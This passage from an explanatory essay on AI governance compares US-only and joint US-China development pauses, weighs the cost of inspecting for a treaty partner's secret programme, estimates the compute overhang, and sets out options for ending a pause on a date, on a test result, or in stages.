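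In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe more than an American one mainly because it lasts longer. The chance of catastrophe is 29% with a 12-month American pause, 27% with a joint pause of the same length, and 7% with a 24-month joint pause. These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its most advanced AI, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes, the chance of catastrophe with the 24-month pause is 79%.

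China's participation would also change each government's incentives. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, your country has a reason to race too. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and the chance to lead the world may not be worth that. Two governments that believed these figures could both prefer to wait, provided each trusted the other to do so.

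Gan is less optimistic and assumes that each country would rather advance secretly while the other waits. Inspectors therefore have to find a secret programme early enough for the other country to respond. A programme that starts on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. One that starts a year into the pause would need 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would need 5.7, because the cheating country has more chips by then. The overhang makes an agreement less stable while it lasts, as well as making the restart more abrupt.

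In Gan's main example, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends this to 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the period is about 25 months. Gan chose the values behind these figures for illustration, so the figures don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The direction of the results is more reliable. If chips stopped accumulating, the time to respond would stop shrinking, which gives negotiators a second reason to limit chip production as well as training.

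A more equal rival is harder to police. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips therefore also makes a joint pause easier to police. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and Gan's results suggest starting before the two countries become more equal.

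### Resuming unprepared, or never deciding

The first way a slowdown can end badly is that development resumes on schedule without better tests or rules. The world would then face the same models no better prepared, and a long slowdown could be worse than none. Gan considers a rule that limits research on stronger models to 7.7% of a company's computing power, stretching the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous models at every level.

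The second is to keep postponing the decision, as Bostrom fears governments would. Each extension enlarges the overhang. At the growth rates in the first example, a complete pause would allow a 56-fold jump after two years, a 420-fold jump after three and a 3,200-fold jump after four. Officials who were afraid to restart after two years could cite the larger jump after four as a reason to wait again.

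A pause could still end suddenly. AI Impacts lists several possible causes, including a court ruling, a repeal, and a "Sputnik moment" in which a rival's success alarms the government. Developers would then resume at full speed, possibly less prepared than if the pause had ended on schedule. A government that asks for an extension should therefore have to name the unfinished work and explain why more time would complete it.

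### Restarting on a date, on a test result or by stages

| Restart | If safety work is late | What happens to the overhang |
|---|---|---|
| On a date | Training resumes anyway | Developers can use all of it at once |
| On a test result | Training waits, perhaps for years | It keeps growing, and developers can then use all of it at once |
| By stages | The next increase waits | Developers use it gradually |

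Ending a slowdown on a fixed date prevents endless delay but leaves the risk at restart unknown, which is why Finke rates it low on accuracy. If the slowdown ends only when a test is passed, its length is unknown. Gan examines a limit on monthly risk that takes 12 months of delay to meet if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 at a quarter. With either of the longer delays, a country acting alone whose rival could catch up in a year would have to restart without passing the test or give up its lead.

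A single test is also a poor basis for permitting a very large jump. A pass gives evidence about models of that size, but the next run might be effectively 56 times as large. Under a staged restart, developers would train a somewhat stronger model, and evaluators would check whether it behaved as the earlier tests had predicted. If it did not, they would learn that the tests were unreliable before anyone trained a much stronger model.

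The first stage of a restart should allow only training runs smaller than those before the pause. After two years, better methods would make a run of the old size as effective as one nine times larger before the pause. To restart at the old level of capability, officials would have to limit runs to about a ninth of the old size.

Officials would then have to choose how fast to raise the limit. In the first example, chips and methods together multiply the value of the largest possible run by 7.5 each year. If officials let the largest permitted run grow at that rate, progress resumes at its old speed but stays two years behind where it would have been. If they allow a 7.5-fold increase every six months, developers use up the overhang in two years. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development at full speed, so the increases should probably become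 smaller as models get stronger.

Stages need inspectors and tests throughout, and every approval raises the problem of shared secrets that Carlsmith describes. They also work badly if a rival isn't taking part, because the rival would catch up while the leader tested each small increase. A country acting alone might do better to set a date for resuming well before its lead runs out, and use tests to decide how large the first new training run can be. Two countries that can verify each other's training have more time for stages. If the evidence at one stage is unclear, they can permit a smaller increase and test again instead of choosing between full resumption and another extension.
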